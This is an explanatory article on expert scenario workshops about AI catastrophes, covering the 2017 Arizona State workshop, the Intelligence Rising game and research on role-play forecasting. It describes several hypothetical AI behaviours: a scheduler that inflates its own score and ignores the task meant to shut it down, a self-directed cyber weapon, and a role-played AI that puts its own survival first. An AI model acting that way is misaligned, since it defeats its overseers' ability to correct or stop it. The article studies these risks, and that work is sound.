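# Expert Workshops on Catastrophic Technology Scenarios

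## What a scenario workshop is

In a scenario workshop, organisers ask specialists who rarely meet how an imagined disaster could happen and how to stop it. The disaster might be a war that starts with a forged video, an epidemic that starts in a laboratory, or a cyberattack that spreads well beyond its target. The specialists might be computer scientists, military officers, lawyers, physicists or civil servants. They spend anything from an afternoon to a few days on the problem, usually in private, and do not have to believe that the scenario will happen as written.

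### The vocabulary

A *scenario* is a described chain of possible events that people use for thinking, not as a prediction. Arizona State University's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the papers for a workshop on how artificial intelligence (AI) might go wrong, contains a short one. Targeted advertising keeps making money while newspapers and other sources of information stagnate. More and more of these sources let brokers tailor their content to each reader in return for a share of the advertising income. Nobody properly oversees the billions of resulting versions, and some of the political or pharmaceutical material seriously harms a minority of readers. Each step is fairly ordinary. Writers spell out the steps largely so that readers who find the ending far-fetched can point to the step they doubt.

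Scholars complain that the word "scenario" is unclear. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces the complaint to a 1991 remark that few techniques in the study of the future had caused so much confusion. But Hughes reviewed the literature and found that most classifications treat a scenario as a succession of events through time, so a single snapshot of the year 2050 would not count.

A *scenario workshop* is a meeting of invited people who examine one or more prepared scenarios together under set rules. At the Arizona meeting, about 40 people spent a weekend on AI disasters, under rules that split them into two teams for each disaster. The *red team* argues for making the bad outcome more likely or worse, and the *blue team* tries to prevent or limit it. TechCentral, reprinting a Bloomberg report, described an exchange about a cyber weapon that hides itself. The blue team argued that so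 advanced an attack would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team thought the attackers could hide behind something innocuous, such as an addictive video game they got innocent people to play.

A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion in which participants say what they or an assigned role would do as a scenario unfolds. For example, a facilitator might announce that a city's water supply has failed, the person playing the mayor says whom she would call, and the facilitator then announces what has happened by evening. In the US government's manual for emergency exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the players work through a list of problems at a simulated moment, and the facilitator reminds them that nobody will blame them for a wrong decision. A scenario workshop differs mainly in that participants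 can step back from the story and argue about whether one event would really follow from another, instead of deciding what to do next.

Organisers do not use these names consistently, so an event's name is weak evidence of what will happen there. In the American manual, a plain "workshop" is a meeting to build a product, such as an emergency plan or a mutual aid agreement, and needs no scenario. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's account of an AI crisis session in Washington, calls the session a "crisis simulation exercise" in one sentence and a "workshop" in the next.

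The last term, *closed-door*, means open only to invited people, with limits on what they may report afterwards. The limits can be quite mild. After a January 2017 conference on AI, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, put online only the videos and slides it had approval to post (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*).

### Four neighbours

Several other formats also use experts to study the future, and they are easiest to tell apart by what each one produces.

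Participants in a scenario workshop discuss questions such as "how could this happen, and where could we break the chain?" They may produce no numbers, and any they did produce would be difficult to score because such questions have no date on which they resolve. In a forecasting tournament, by contrast, contestants give probabilities for questions such as "will this treaty enter into force by June?", and the organisers score them once the answer is known. The lack of scoring is a real drawback of workshops, because participants with poor judgement may never find out, as forecasters eventually do.

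In a Delphi survey, experts revise their judgements over several anonymous rounds. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, an American research institute that grew out of military work. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), the method assumes that hand-picked experts will move towards a consensus that can serve as evidence if organisers ask them the same questions several times and show them one another's answers without names. To keep their answers independent, participants in an experiment at RAND sat in separate cubicles, as a photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows.

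A scenario workshop rests on roughly the opposite assumption, that a physicist and a bank regulator will learn more if they can interrupt each other. The drawback is that eminent or loud participants can sway the rest, which the cubicles were meant to prevent. Helmer himself saw the appeal of this approach. In a 1967 passage that appears in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he argued that a simulated conflict with an intelligent opponent forces even a narrow specialist to consider aspects of a problem that would normally influence his opinion less.

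A military wargame produces the moves of opposing players and their reasons for making them. NATO's wargaming handbook requires that the players make decisions, that something creates friction (an adversary, scarce resources or missing information), and that the decisions have consequences to which the players must respond. Those consequences have to be adjudicated by an expert, a rulebook, a computer model or agreement among the players. A workshop with red and blue teams looks like a wargame but is often closer to a debate. The blue team proposes a defence, the red team explains why it would fail, and there may be nobody to rule on who was right. Most of the limitations the handbook lists also apply to workshops. A wargame is not a prediction, it cannot be repeated exactly, and its results are only as good as its participants.

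An academic conference produces finished papers, or at least starts from them. The names are especially unhelpful here because many academic conferences are called workshops. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) announces an "international workshop" in Phoenix, a year before the Arizona State meeting and on a related subject, with invited talks, tutorials, submitted papers and panels. Speakers at such an event defend conclusions they have already reached, whereas participants in a scenario workshop may well arrive without a settled view on the problem, and some will spend most of the day outside their own field.

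Some events are hard to classify this way. Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a scenario exploration exercise, a tabletop exercise and a strategic simulation game, and discusses its limitations "as an AI wargame". It meets NATO's criteria for a wargame because it has rivals, friction and consequences. But its designers built it mainly to teach, the policy actions are open-ended, and the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator's judgement, so in practice much of a session is an informed conversation about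 plausible consequences.

*The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the British armed forces' Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, classifies exercises more loosely, on a spectrum from facilitated discussion through tabletop exercises to full adversarial wargames. Most scenario workshops belong near the discussion end, while Intelligence Rising belongs somewhere past the middle, toward the wargame end.

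### Where the format came from

Much of the method goes back to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND and later founded the Hudson Institute. His book *On Thermonuclear War* describes a series of hypothetical wars, estimating the dead and explaining how survivors would live and rebuild. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* connects the book with his reputation as a cynical cold warrior. His own defence of the technique in *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) is more practical than that reputation suggests. Scenarios force analysts to deal with details they could avoid in abstract discussion. They also supply artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, which is probably the best argument for using them to study catastrophes, since events such as nuclear war have few or no precedents.

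Kahn also addressed the objection that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. He replied that scenarios are not predictions, that critics cannot be sure what departs from an unknown future, and that a bad scenario is a reason to criticise that scenario, not the method. His reply seems right as far as it goes, but a scenario can change what people expect even when its author has told them not to treat it as a forecast. Kahn conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out. In a workshop, the organiser decides which disasters are left out by choosing the scenarios.

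The oil company Royal Dutch Shell turned scenarios into a tool for getting managers to talk. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead. That year it also assigned a veteran employee, Ted Newland, to think about the future. Pierre Wack, who knew Kahn's work, joined him from Shell's French company. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, the American school of scenario-writing had come to assign probabilities to outcomes, while a French school concentrated on what ought to happen. Newland and Wack avoided both approaches and wanted scenarios to be plausible first of all.

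Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled that one of their early efforts gave top management four internally consistent scenarios covering a wide range of futures, but the managers could not use them to make any decisions. He concluded that the goal of such first-generation scenarios "is not action but understanding", and that they were useful mainly for building better ones. His team then studied the oil producers one by one. Iran's reserves, for example, would soon start to fall relative to its output, so Iran would have reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. The team's 1973 scenarios treated business as usual as implausible, and the oil embargo came a few months later.

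That story made the technique famous, and the people who tell it are mostly insiders. Wack ran the unit, and Wilkinson and Kupers both used to work for Shell. They also acknowledge that the practice came close to shutting down at least three times and that top management largely ignored it in the 1980s. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that scenario planning took root only with training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system. An article in strategy+business reports a complaint that the method had shrunk over time into a three- or four-day event, after which people feel they have expanded their thinking and go back to business as usual.

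The other source of scenario workshops was meetings of scientists. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to debate the hazards of their own new techniques for recombining DNA. Neither depended on a written scenario, but they contributed the idea that the people who understand a technology best should meet to discuss the harm it could do before that harm occurs.

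### A place among the tools

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the ways people try to think about where AI is going. Some need only an author, such as novels, films, and books in which an economist or philosopher extends the reasoning of one discipline. Others collect views or evidence from many people through expert surveys, public polls, interdisciplinary studies and formal reviews of research. Others extrapolate trends in data. The last group is interactive and includes participatory workshops, video games and role-play.

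Scenario workshops fit two of Avin's categories. They resemble his interdisciplinary studies because they invite a mix of experts. He thought such studies offer a more holistic view than any single field can, along with direct access to policymakers, but are prone to groupthink and conservatism and struggle to choose a scope that is neither too narrow nor unmanageable. They also resemble his participatory workshops because participants work through possible futures together. Participatory workshops can lend legitimacy to policy advice, but they need money, skilled facilitators and a lot of busy people's time. Avin knew of no participatory exercise on the long-term future of AI when he wrote the chapter, but by July 2024 he and two colleagues had run 43 games of one, Intelligence Rising.

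He did not think that any of these tools could reliably predict the future of AI, or that one was better than all the others. He hoped they would lead to fewer surprises and give people common languages for arguing about the futures they want. Expert surveys do little to create such languages because, as he pointed out, they record what people think but not why. In a workshop, someone can ask participants for their reasons.

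### What can come out of one

The organisers of the Arizona workshop had several aims, which also apply to the format in general. They wanted solutions, such as rules, technical defences or research topics. Participants from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge came home with a few, and CSER's *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes* mentions new regulation for automated finance and healthcare as one area to pursue. The organisers also hoped to start conversations and combine ideas from different disciplines, so that participants would understand one another better afterwards. They planned to make public materials from the closed sessions for people who had not attended.

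Scholars of scenarios have long disagreed about which kind of product matters most. Hughes distinguishes processes in which a scenario's content leads directly to a decision from those in which what people learn along the way matters more than the reliability of the finished text. The choice affects how to judge whether a workshop worked. Outsiders can assess a proposed regulation on its merits and read a published report. It is much harder for them to check whether a cryptographer and a diplomat have come to understand each other, and the participants' warm feelings on the last afternoon are poor evidence of it. The aims can also conflict, because the privacy that lets an official admit to being confused limits what the workshop can publish.

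## The 2017 Arizona workshop, step by step

The Arizona workshop met in Tempe from Friday 24 to Sunday 26 February 2017. It makes a good worked example because the public can now read the emailed instructions to participants and the 20-page *briefing book* that came with them. A briefing book contains the scenario texts, questions and readings that participants get before a workshop. Both documents are in the *Epstein Library*, the US Department of Justice's public collection of files on the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. One of the organisers had forwarded the email to him. Bloomberg reported some participants' views of the workshop a few days later.

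### Organisers, funders and participants

Three people organised the workshop. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, had co-founded Skype, CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist, directed the Origins Project, the Arizona State programme that hosted the meeting.

Planning took about two years, and the backers disagreed on the tone. Krauss told Bloomberg that some of the more pessimistic backers had found Horvitz too positive about AI. Horvitz thought the public would trust AI only if people aired all their concerns about it. That argument gave optimists a reason to hold a workshop on disasters, which may be how the two camps managed to plan one together.

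Krauss made a similar point in ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?*, which announced a debate between the three organisers on the Saturday evening. He said the purpose was not to make people afraid of the future. Anyone could buy a ticket for the debate, but the workshop was closed. RT's *'Who's in control?' Scientists gather to discuss AI doomsday scenarios* described the debate and workshop as one event.

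Tallinn and Elon Musk funded the workshop, according to University of Michigan's *AI* (2017), a short notice about it. RT wrote that the two men paid for part of it. Nobody seems to have published the sum, but older emails give some idea of what the Origins Project's workshops cost. In *Kraus*, Epstein and Kahn (2014) discussed a pledge to the project and a budget of $1.6 million a year for ten workshops and a few public events, which comes to at most $160,000 a workshop, including staff. (This Kahn is Richard Kahn, Epstein's accountant, not the nuclear strategist.) The planned topics included the future of AI, and Scientific American reports that Epstein supported the project financially while Krauss led it. But the emails predate the workshop by more than two years, and they do not show that any of the pledge paid for it.

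Bloomberg counted about 40 participants. The final list, Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop* (2017), has 29 participants and nine observers. Four of the 29 worked for Microsoft. Six came from organisations that study existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), and three from government or military bodies, including the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. Most of the others were academics, mainly computer scientists. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, came from OpenAI. Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and David McAllester contributed ideas but could not attend.

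### Homework and the six areas

Bloomberg reported that the organisers first asked participants to submit, as homework, worst cases that AI might cause. The entries had to be realistic, using only technology that already existed or looked possible, and set between five and 25 years in the future. The lower limit presumably kept out problems already in the news, while the upper one left less room for speculation.

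On Monday 20 February, four days before the start, Krauss and Huggins (2017), in *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*, told participants what had become of their entries. (Amelia Huggins, the Origins Project's executive director, sent the email on behalf of the three organisers.) The organisers had pooled the entries with other material, including their own reflections, into six areas, and had chosen a chair for each. The areas in Arizona State University's briefing book are these:

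| Area | Chair | What goes wrong | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Michael Wellman | Trading programs deceive other traders | 1 |
| Democracy, information and identity | Shahar Avin | Personalised persuasion and forgery leave people unable to trust what they read and see | 5 |
| War and peace | Bart Selman | Automated forces react to a false signal | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | Kathleen Fisher | A cyber weapon acts on its own and spreads | 5 |
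| Goals and inadvertent side effects | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | A program takes over its owner's computers | 2 |
| Deep societal influences | Gireeja Ranade | People gradually hand their decisions to AI advisers | 4 |

The accounts differ on how the organisers got from the homework to this list. According to Bloomberg, the entrants with the "winning" nightmares led the panels. RT softened this, saying they helped lead them. According to the University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*, the organisers selected several entries, including Wellman's. Krauss and Huggins mention no winners. According to their email, the organisers merged the submissions and then picked the chairs by interests and background.

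The email is probably the better evidence, because the organisers wrote it before the event for people who had to act on it. But Bloomberg was nearly right. The briefing book credits the contributors to each text, and five of the six chairs are credited on the text they presented. Selman is the exception, though he may be one of the unnamed "others" credited on the war text alongside Horvitz, Musk and Russell.

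A pooled text may contain several stories that do not quite fit together, which makes it harder to defend step by step than a single author's story. The cybersecurity text has at least four: a state's secret weapon, a defensive program that misfires, criminals with better tools, and a general cyberwar that breaks the internet. The organisers warned that some descriptions were more specific than others.

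### Inside a briefing text

The democracy text is the most complete, with five parts: background, a trajectory (the step-by-step chain of events), questions for discussion, goals for the session and a reading list. The text on goals and side effects has only the first three, but it shows most clearly how the background relates to the trajectory.

It draws on two ideas from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that a system's goal can be entirely unrelated to how capable the system is, so a very capable system might pursue something trivial. The second is that a few sub-goals, such as continuing to run and gaining more resources, help with a great many goals. One suggested safeguard is to limit the resources a system can reach, and Arizona State University's contributors then try to imagine how that could fail in an ordinary company.

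In their trajectory, a team at a large technology company has to improve how its data centres share out computing tasks. The team takes a reinforcement learning package that colleagues have already built, software that learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. The software has data on how busy each machine is, which tasks are waiting, how urgent they are and how long earlier tasks took. It uses this data to assign each task to a machine. Its score is the time that tasks take, weighted by priority, and lower is better.

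The scheduler does well in tests on its own dedicated machines, so the company puts it into service. A few months later it begins to run out of memory. An engineer fixes this by switching it from a fixed allowance to one that grows with its needs. From then on, the scheduler's own learning runs are among the tasks it assigns to machines, and it starts launching more and more of them at very high priority. The contributors label this last step a "stretch". The company's engineers notice the problem and submit a task to shut the scheduler down, but the scheduler never assigns that task to a machine. Somebody has to switch off the servers by hand, and some are in remote places.

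Nobody in the trajectory means any harm, and the fatal decision is a routine repair. The danger differs slightly from the one in the background section, where the contributors worry that a system will get around its limits by, for example, disguising its work as somebody else's. In the trajectory, an engineer removes the limit, so the scheduler doesn't have to get around it.

A specialist would probably question the step where the scheduler floods the company with its own tasks. Why would that improve its score? The contributors' answer is that more learning makes it a better scheduler. There is another possible answer, but it depends on how the company calculates the score, which they leave open. Suppose two customers' tasks, each with priority 1, take ten minutes each. The weighted average is ten minutes. Now the scheduler adds eight tasks of its own, each with priority 10 and each taking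 one minute. The weighted average becomes

(2 × 1 × 10 + 8 × 10 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1 + 8 × 10) = 100 ÷ 82,

or about 1.2 minutes. The scheduler now looks eight times better, and no customer has gained anything. If the company uses the weighted total instead of the average, the same trick takes the score from 20 to 100, which is worse, and the scheduler has no reason to try it.

A written trajectory lets red and blue teams argue about details like this. A blue team could propose an easy fix, which is to count only customers' tasks. A red team could reply that the contributors' original reason still stands, since a scheduler that learns more will also serve customers faster.

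The text ends with questions for the session about how designers could deal with such a problem in advance, what kind of high-level monitoring might catch it, and whether the same methods would help with worries about AI in the more distant future. Goals and readings appear only in the other texts. The goals in the financial one include identifying very costly outcomes and finding regulation, monitoring or market designs that might prevent them. Its two readings are a research paper on the ethics of trading programs, which Wellman co-wrote, and *The Fear Index*, a thriller by Robert Harris.

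### The other five texts

The financial text has no trajectory. It explains that markets are an obvious target because they are almost entirely electronic, they reward speed, and there is a lot of money to be made. Human traders already cheat by "spoofing", which means misleading others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. The contributors feared that AI would let manipulators attack on a much larger scale and adapt whenever somebody learned to detect them. They left the participants to supply the costly scenarios and say when these might happen.

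The war text combines two trends: armed forces automate their sensors and responses to gain an advantage in speed, which leaves people less time to check anything, and forgeries improve. A third party that wanted a war could fake a statement by a national leader, and the side that received it might respond before anyone found out it was false. An accidental false alarm could have the same result. The contributors cited a 2012 US Department of Defense directive that requires weapon systems to leave commanders an appropriate level of judgement over the use of force. They said it was unclear how anyone could meet that goal under such time pressure.

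The democracy text includes the story about customised news and advertising, but much of it is about forgery. The contributors thought people would inevitably be able to make fake audio and video indistinguishable from the real thing. They expected that by 2030 anyone would probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that read as though a close friend had written it, which language models could do years earlier.

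In the main cybersecurity story, a state builds a program to work inside an enemy's isolated network. The program can rarely contact its makers, so it has to decide when to act with only partial knowledge of where it is. Once the technology exists, criminals may get hold of it, and a program that misreads its surroundings might shut down an air traffic centre or a stock exchange. The contributors suggested a "kill switch" or a limited lifetime, but conceded that limiting such a weapon while keeping it useful would probably be very hard. They expected the first ones in less than 15 years, and pointed to a contest between automated hacking systems that DARPA, the American military's research agency, organised in Las Vegas in August 2016. The winning system then came last in a tournament against human teams. The contributors thought this resembled the early history of computer chess and Go,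 in which programs began well below human players and soon overtook them.

They also described the opposite case, a program that defends a network. It could mistake a system administrator's maintenance for an attack and stop it, or two such programs could mistake each other for intruders.

The sixth text, a long story about healthcare, is the strangest of the set because its outcome is not obviously bad. A company sells doctors a device that listens to consultations and offers advice aloud. Patients do better, insurers save money, and the government backs the device. By 2030 it gives better advice than any doctor, though experts can no longer see how it reaches its conclusions. Some patients die because of its decisions, and the courts rule that the benefits to everyone else outweigh these deaths. By 2040 it has begun to change patients' beliefs and behavior, and by 2050 AI systems govern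 how people live in much of the world. Most people are healthier and happier as a result. There also seem to be fewer disabled people than expected, and hardly anyone can find out why, because the system controls the health data.

A red team asked to make this outcome worse, or a blue team asked to prevent it, would first need to agree on what was wrong with it. The story also breaks the organisers' 25-year limit, because its most troubling part comes after 2042.

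### Red and blue

The briefing book had already described the disaster, so Krauss and Huggins instructed the red team to think of ways to make it more expensive, longer or harder to deal with, and of arguments for why attempts to stop it would fail. The blue team had to look for designs, policies, regulations or treaties that would prevent the outcome or reduce its cost. The organisers also asked the blue team what early evidence might warn people that it was coming.

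Krauss and Huggins told participants that each of them had a place on teams for two outcomes. On the actual list, twenty people had two places, the six chairs each had one in addition to their own session, the physicist Frank Wilczek had three, and two people had only one. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is missing from what looks like an earlier version of Arizona State University's team list, so the organisers probably added him late.

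Twenty-one participants sat on at least two teams, and 15 of them were on the same side every time, eight on red and seven on blue. Of the six people from organisations that study existential risks, five were only on red teams and the sixth, Avin, was blue. So the people who worried about AI disasters professionally mostly had to argue that such disasters would be hard to stop. Horvitz, the optimist, was red both times, and may have learned more from arguing that side than they did.

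This made sense if the aim was to get the strongest case from each side, because people argue best for what they already know. Making everyone switch sides would probably have done more to help participants understand one another.

### The timetable

The organisers asked the chairs to send their presentations to their groups by Thursday evening if they could. On Friday, from late morning to early afternoon, the six groups met one after another for half an hour each to prepare, so that nobody had to be in two meetings at once. A chair and eight or nine team members would have had only about three minutes each if they had shared the time equally. The groups could meet again after dinner.

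Red and blue were halves of the same group, and the instructions gave them a single slot, so they apparently prepared together or at least side by side. In a wargame, the two sides normally keep their plans secret from each other.

The sessions filled Saturday and Sunday morning. In each one, the chair presented the scenario for 10 minutes, the blue team and then the red team commented for 15 minutes each, and everyone discussed it for 45 minutes. The six 85-minute sessions took eight and a half hours, excluding breaks, of which four and a half were open discussion.

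The red and blue team portion got most of the press attention but took up only about a third of the time. Each member of a four-person team had less than four minutes to speak. The open discussion was longer, but it would have given each of the 29 participants only about a minute and a half if they had shared it equally. No record of who spoke has become public, but groups of this size rarely share the time equally.

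The order of speakers also mattered. The blue team went first and had to respond to the scenario as the chair presented it. The red team could then attack the blue team's proposals as well. The blue team had no fixed time to reply, though it could answer in the open discussion along with everyone else. This order tends to favour the pessimists, since the audience hears a defence and then the reasons it would fail, but the reverse order would have had its own bias. The organisers seem to have known they were trying things out, because they thanked participants for taking part in an "experiment".

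### What the teams came up with

Bloomberg reported the teams' arguments in only two of the six areas. On cyberattack, the blue team expected to detect the weapon by its computing and communication, but the red team expected attackers to disguise both. John Launchbury, who directed an office at DARPA, told Bloomberg that the blue team had not done well.

Launchbury was on the red team for that session, according to the team list, but the press reports don't mention this. He was therefore judging a contest he had taken part in, and the workshop had no referee. His verdict may still be right, because the weapon in the briefing book communicates very little with its makers, so half of the blue team's argument contradicted the premise of the scenario.

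The blue team for market manipulation proposed treating manipulators like malicious software. Security companies recognise much of that software by comparing it with a database of known attacks, and regulators or exchanges might do the same with trading behaviour. Wellman, who had written the scenario and was on neither team, thought the approach could be useful in finance. The proposal seems to be the kind of result the organisers wanted from mixing disciplines, since it applies a standard computer security tool to another field. One of the four blue team members, Yan Shoshitaishvili, was also on the blue team for cybersecurity.

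The proposal's weakness is that a database of known tricks helps least against a program that invents new ones. The briefing book's contributors had warned that adaptive manipulators might keep evading known methods of detection. The database could still stop the many cheats who copy existing methods, which may be enough to justify it. Bloomberg did not report whether the red team raised the objection.

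For the other four areas, there are mostly hopes and topics for further work. Launchbury hoped that the presence of policy specialists would lead to agreements on rules for cyberwar, automated weapons and robot troops. CSER, which had sent Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin, reported "numerous actionable take-home messages". Apart from the ideas for regulation in finance and healthcare, it named only one, which was to look further into where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap. None of this shows whether any team found a defence that survived the discussion. CSER was also hardly a neutral judge, since Tallinn had co-founded it and both of the researchers it sent had chaired sessions. Still, the interest in security lasted, and a year later four of the participants co-wrote a well-known report on malicious uses of AI.

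Krauss was fairly cautious about the results. He told Bloomberg that the workshop had informed his thinking about the Doomsday Clock, the symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, whose board of sponsors he chaired. He also thought that some things that look cataclysmic may turn out to be fine. He said the Origins Project might hold further workshops, each on just one or two of the scenarios. Given the timetable, that seems worth trying, because with a whole weekend for the cyber weapon, the blue team could have prepared a better defence after the red team's reply.

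## Other ways to run a scenario: role-play, simulated councils and scenario sets

Participants at the Arizona workshop argued about what attackers, companies and governments would do, but didn't have to play them. In role-plays and simulated councils, participants have to take on such roles, while a scenario set gives them several futures to compare. These formats differ mostly in what participants receive, what they have to do, who decides what happens next, and what the organisers record.

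### Role-play

In July 2017, five months after chairing the Arizona session on democracy, Shahar Avin tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It grew into Intelligence Rising and had no fixed rules for its first two years. The designers experimented with extra teams, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that players who could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

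In 2019 a five-day design session at the institute produced a structured version. Each team got a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. A "technology tree" showed which research led to which products. It ended in "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams could keep their actions secret from rivals. A later online version added conditions for winning and for everybody losing, and a list of "concerns", which are harms that new AI products cause unless a team uses its actions to deal with them.

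A turn covers about two years. In the first few turns, players tend to talk about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, while the companies recruit researchers and the governments try to win the companies over. Spying also starts early. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn because of unaddressed harms or hostile moves between the United States and China. By then the teams have usually split into national blocs. The Chinese government and its company often sit at one table and plan together, while the American companies bargain with their government and quite often act without its knowledge.

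Near the end, China tends to nationalise its company, and the American companies may partner with their government. Often several teams reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system leads to a bad outcome for everyone. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks before the leader can deploy.

The facilitators' study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours a game. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Three facilitators separately listed what they had noticed, and a fourth author, who had not run any of the games, helped them group their notes into twelve recurring patterns.

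In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. Most strikingly, no team ever took it, although many players came from circles that worry about AI safety and the company teams had spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Real companies might well do the same. But players have little to lose by gambling because the game ends after the last turn, while real executives would have to live with the result. In some games, players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, and those games often ended well, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

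Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over its chip factories, which set Western AI companies back but did not stop them.

Some of the patterns come partly from the rules. Government teams nearly always reacted too late, but this reflects the designers' view of the world as well as the players' choices. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They also made the technology advance faster than they expected, though real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

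The facilitators acknowledge that they designed and ran the game, judged what happened in it and then wrote about it. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, and much of their account of the others comes from memory, helped by reports they wrote for some clients. They had the impression that playing changed people's beliefs, but only before-and-after measurements could confirm this.

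The players were mostly young, well educated and well off, from Europe and North America, and they were more comfortable in Western roles. Teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, and did so more consistently. Over the years the facilitators grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, although they had largely been watching Westerners act out their own idea of how China would behave.

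The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, runs a role-play based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI surpasses the best human researchers by the end of 2027. The written scenario has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity, and the players explore others. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, described a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president and a chief of staff. One man represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. The players chose their characters' actions and a facilitator guided the story, but AI's abilities grew at the pace set by the written scenario. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the teams' research advances the technology.

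Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Rolling dice is a good solution because the players do not have to agree beforehand on whether AI will turn out well. A harder problem, as Adler pointed out, is that a human has to think up the plans of an AI that is supposed to become cleverer than any human. Players who stop his plans might still have no chance against a real superintelligence, so a peaceful ending is only weak evidence that people could cope with one.

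### Does role-play predict real decisions?

Treating recurring behaviour in a game as a clue to what real governments would do assumes that people playing roles decide roughly as the real parties would. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested this assumption on past conflicts, comparing role-play with ordinary judgement and with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an electricity company whose executives role-played the managers of the generating companies in their market. The results differed so much from what the executives expected that they ignored the exercise. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

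Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. For each conflict, everybody received the same description and the same short list of possible decisions. Some participants, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same using their expertise. Other participants, again mostly students, acted out the conflict in small groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two managers, two union representatives and a mediator put on name badges and arranged their own meetings. If the two sides had not settled within half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help.

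The percentages of correct forecasts were:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A proposed distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's board and its consumers | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
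| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts. The game theorists' small lead over unaided judgement comes almost entirely from the drug company conflict. Without it, the game theorists average 28% accuracy and the unaided forecasters 27%.

One objection was that Green's choice of conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage. He first replied, in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), that his commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then added three conflicts of types game theory experts preferred. Green (2004) reported in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* that, over eight conflicts, predictions from role-play were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for unaided students.

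The game theorists may also not have used much game theory. In the first study, Green had five economics students rate the experts' explanations, and the average score for applying game theory was 2.2 out of 10. Only 21 of the 558 people he approached sent in forecasts, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Spending longer made little difference to their accuracy.

J. Scott Armstrong argued in a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, that the biases in Green's design favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger than Green found. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since 119 of the 158 role-plays in the first study came from earlier research by him and his colleagues.

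Each role-play forecast took about six people, whereas most of the unaided forecasters worked alone or in pairs, so some of the gain may come from several people thinking a problem through together. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, however many groups act out each one.

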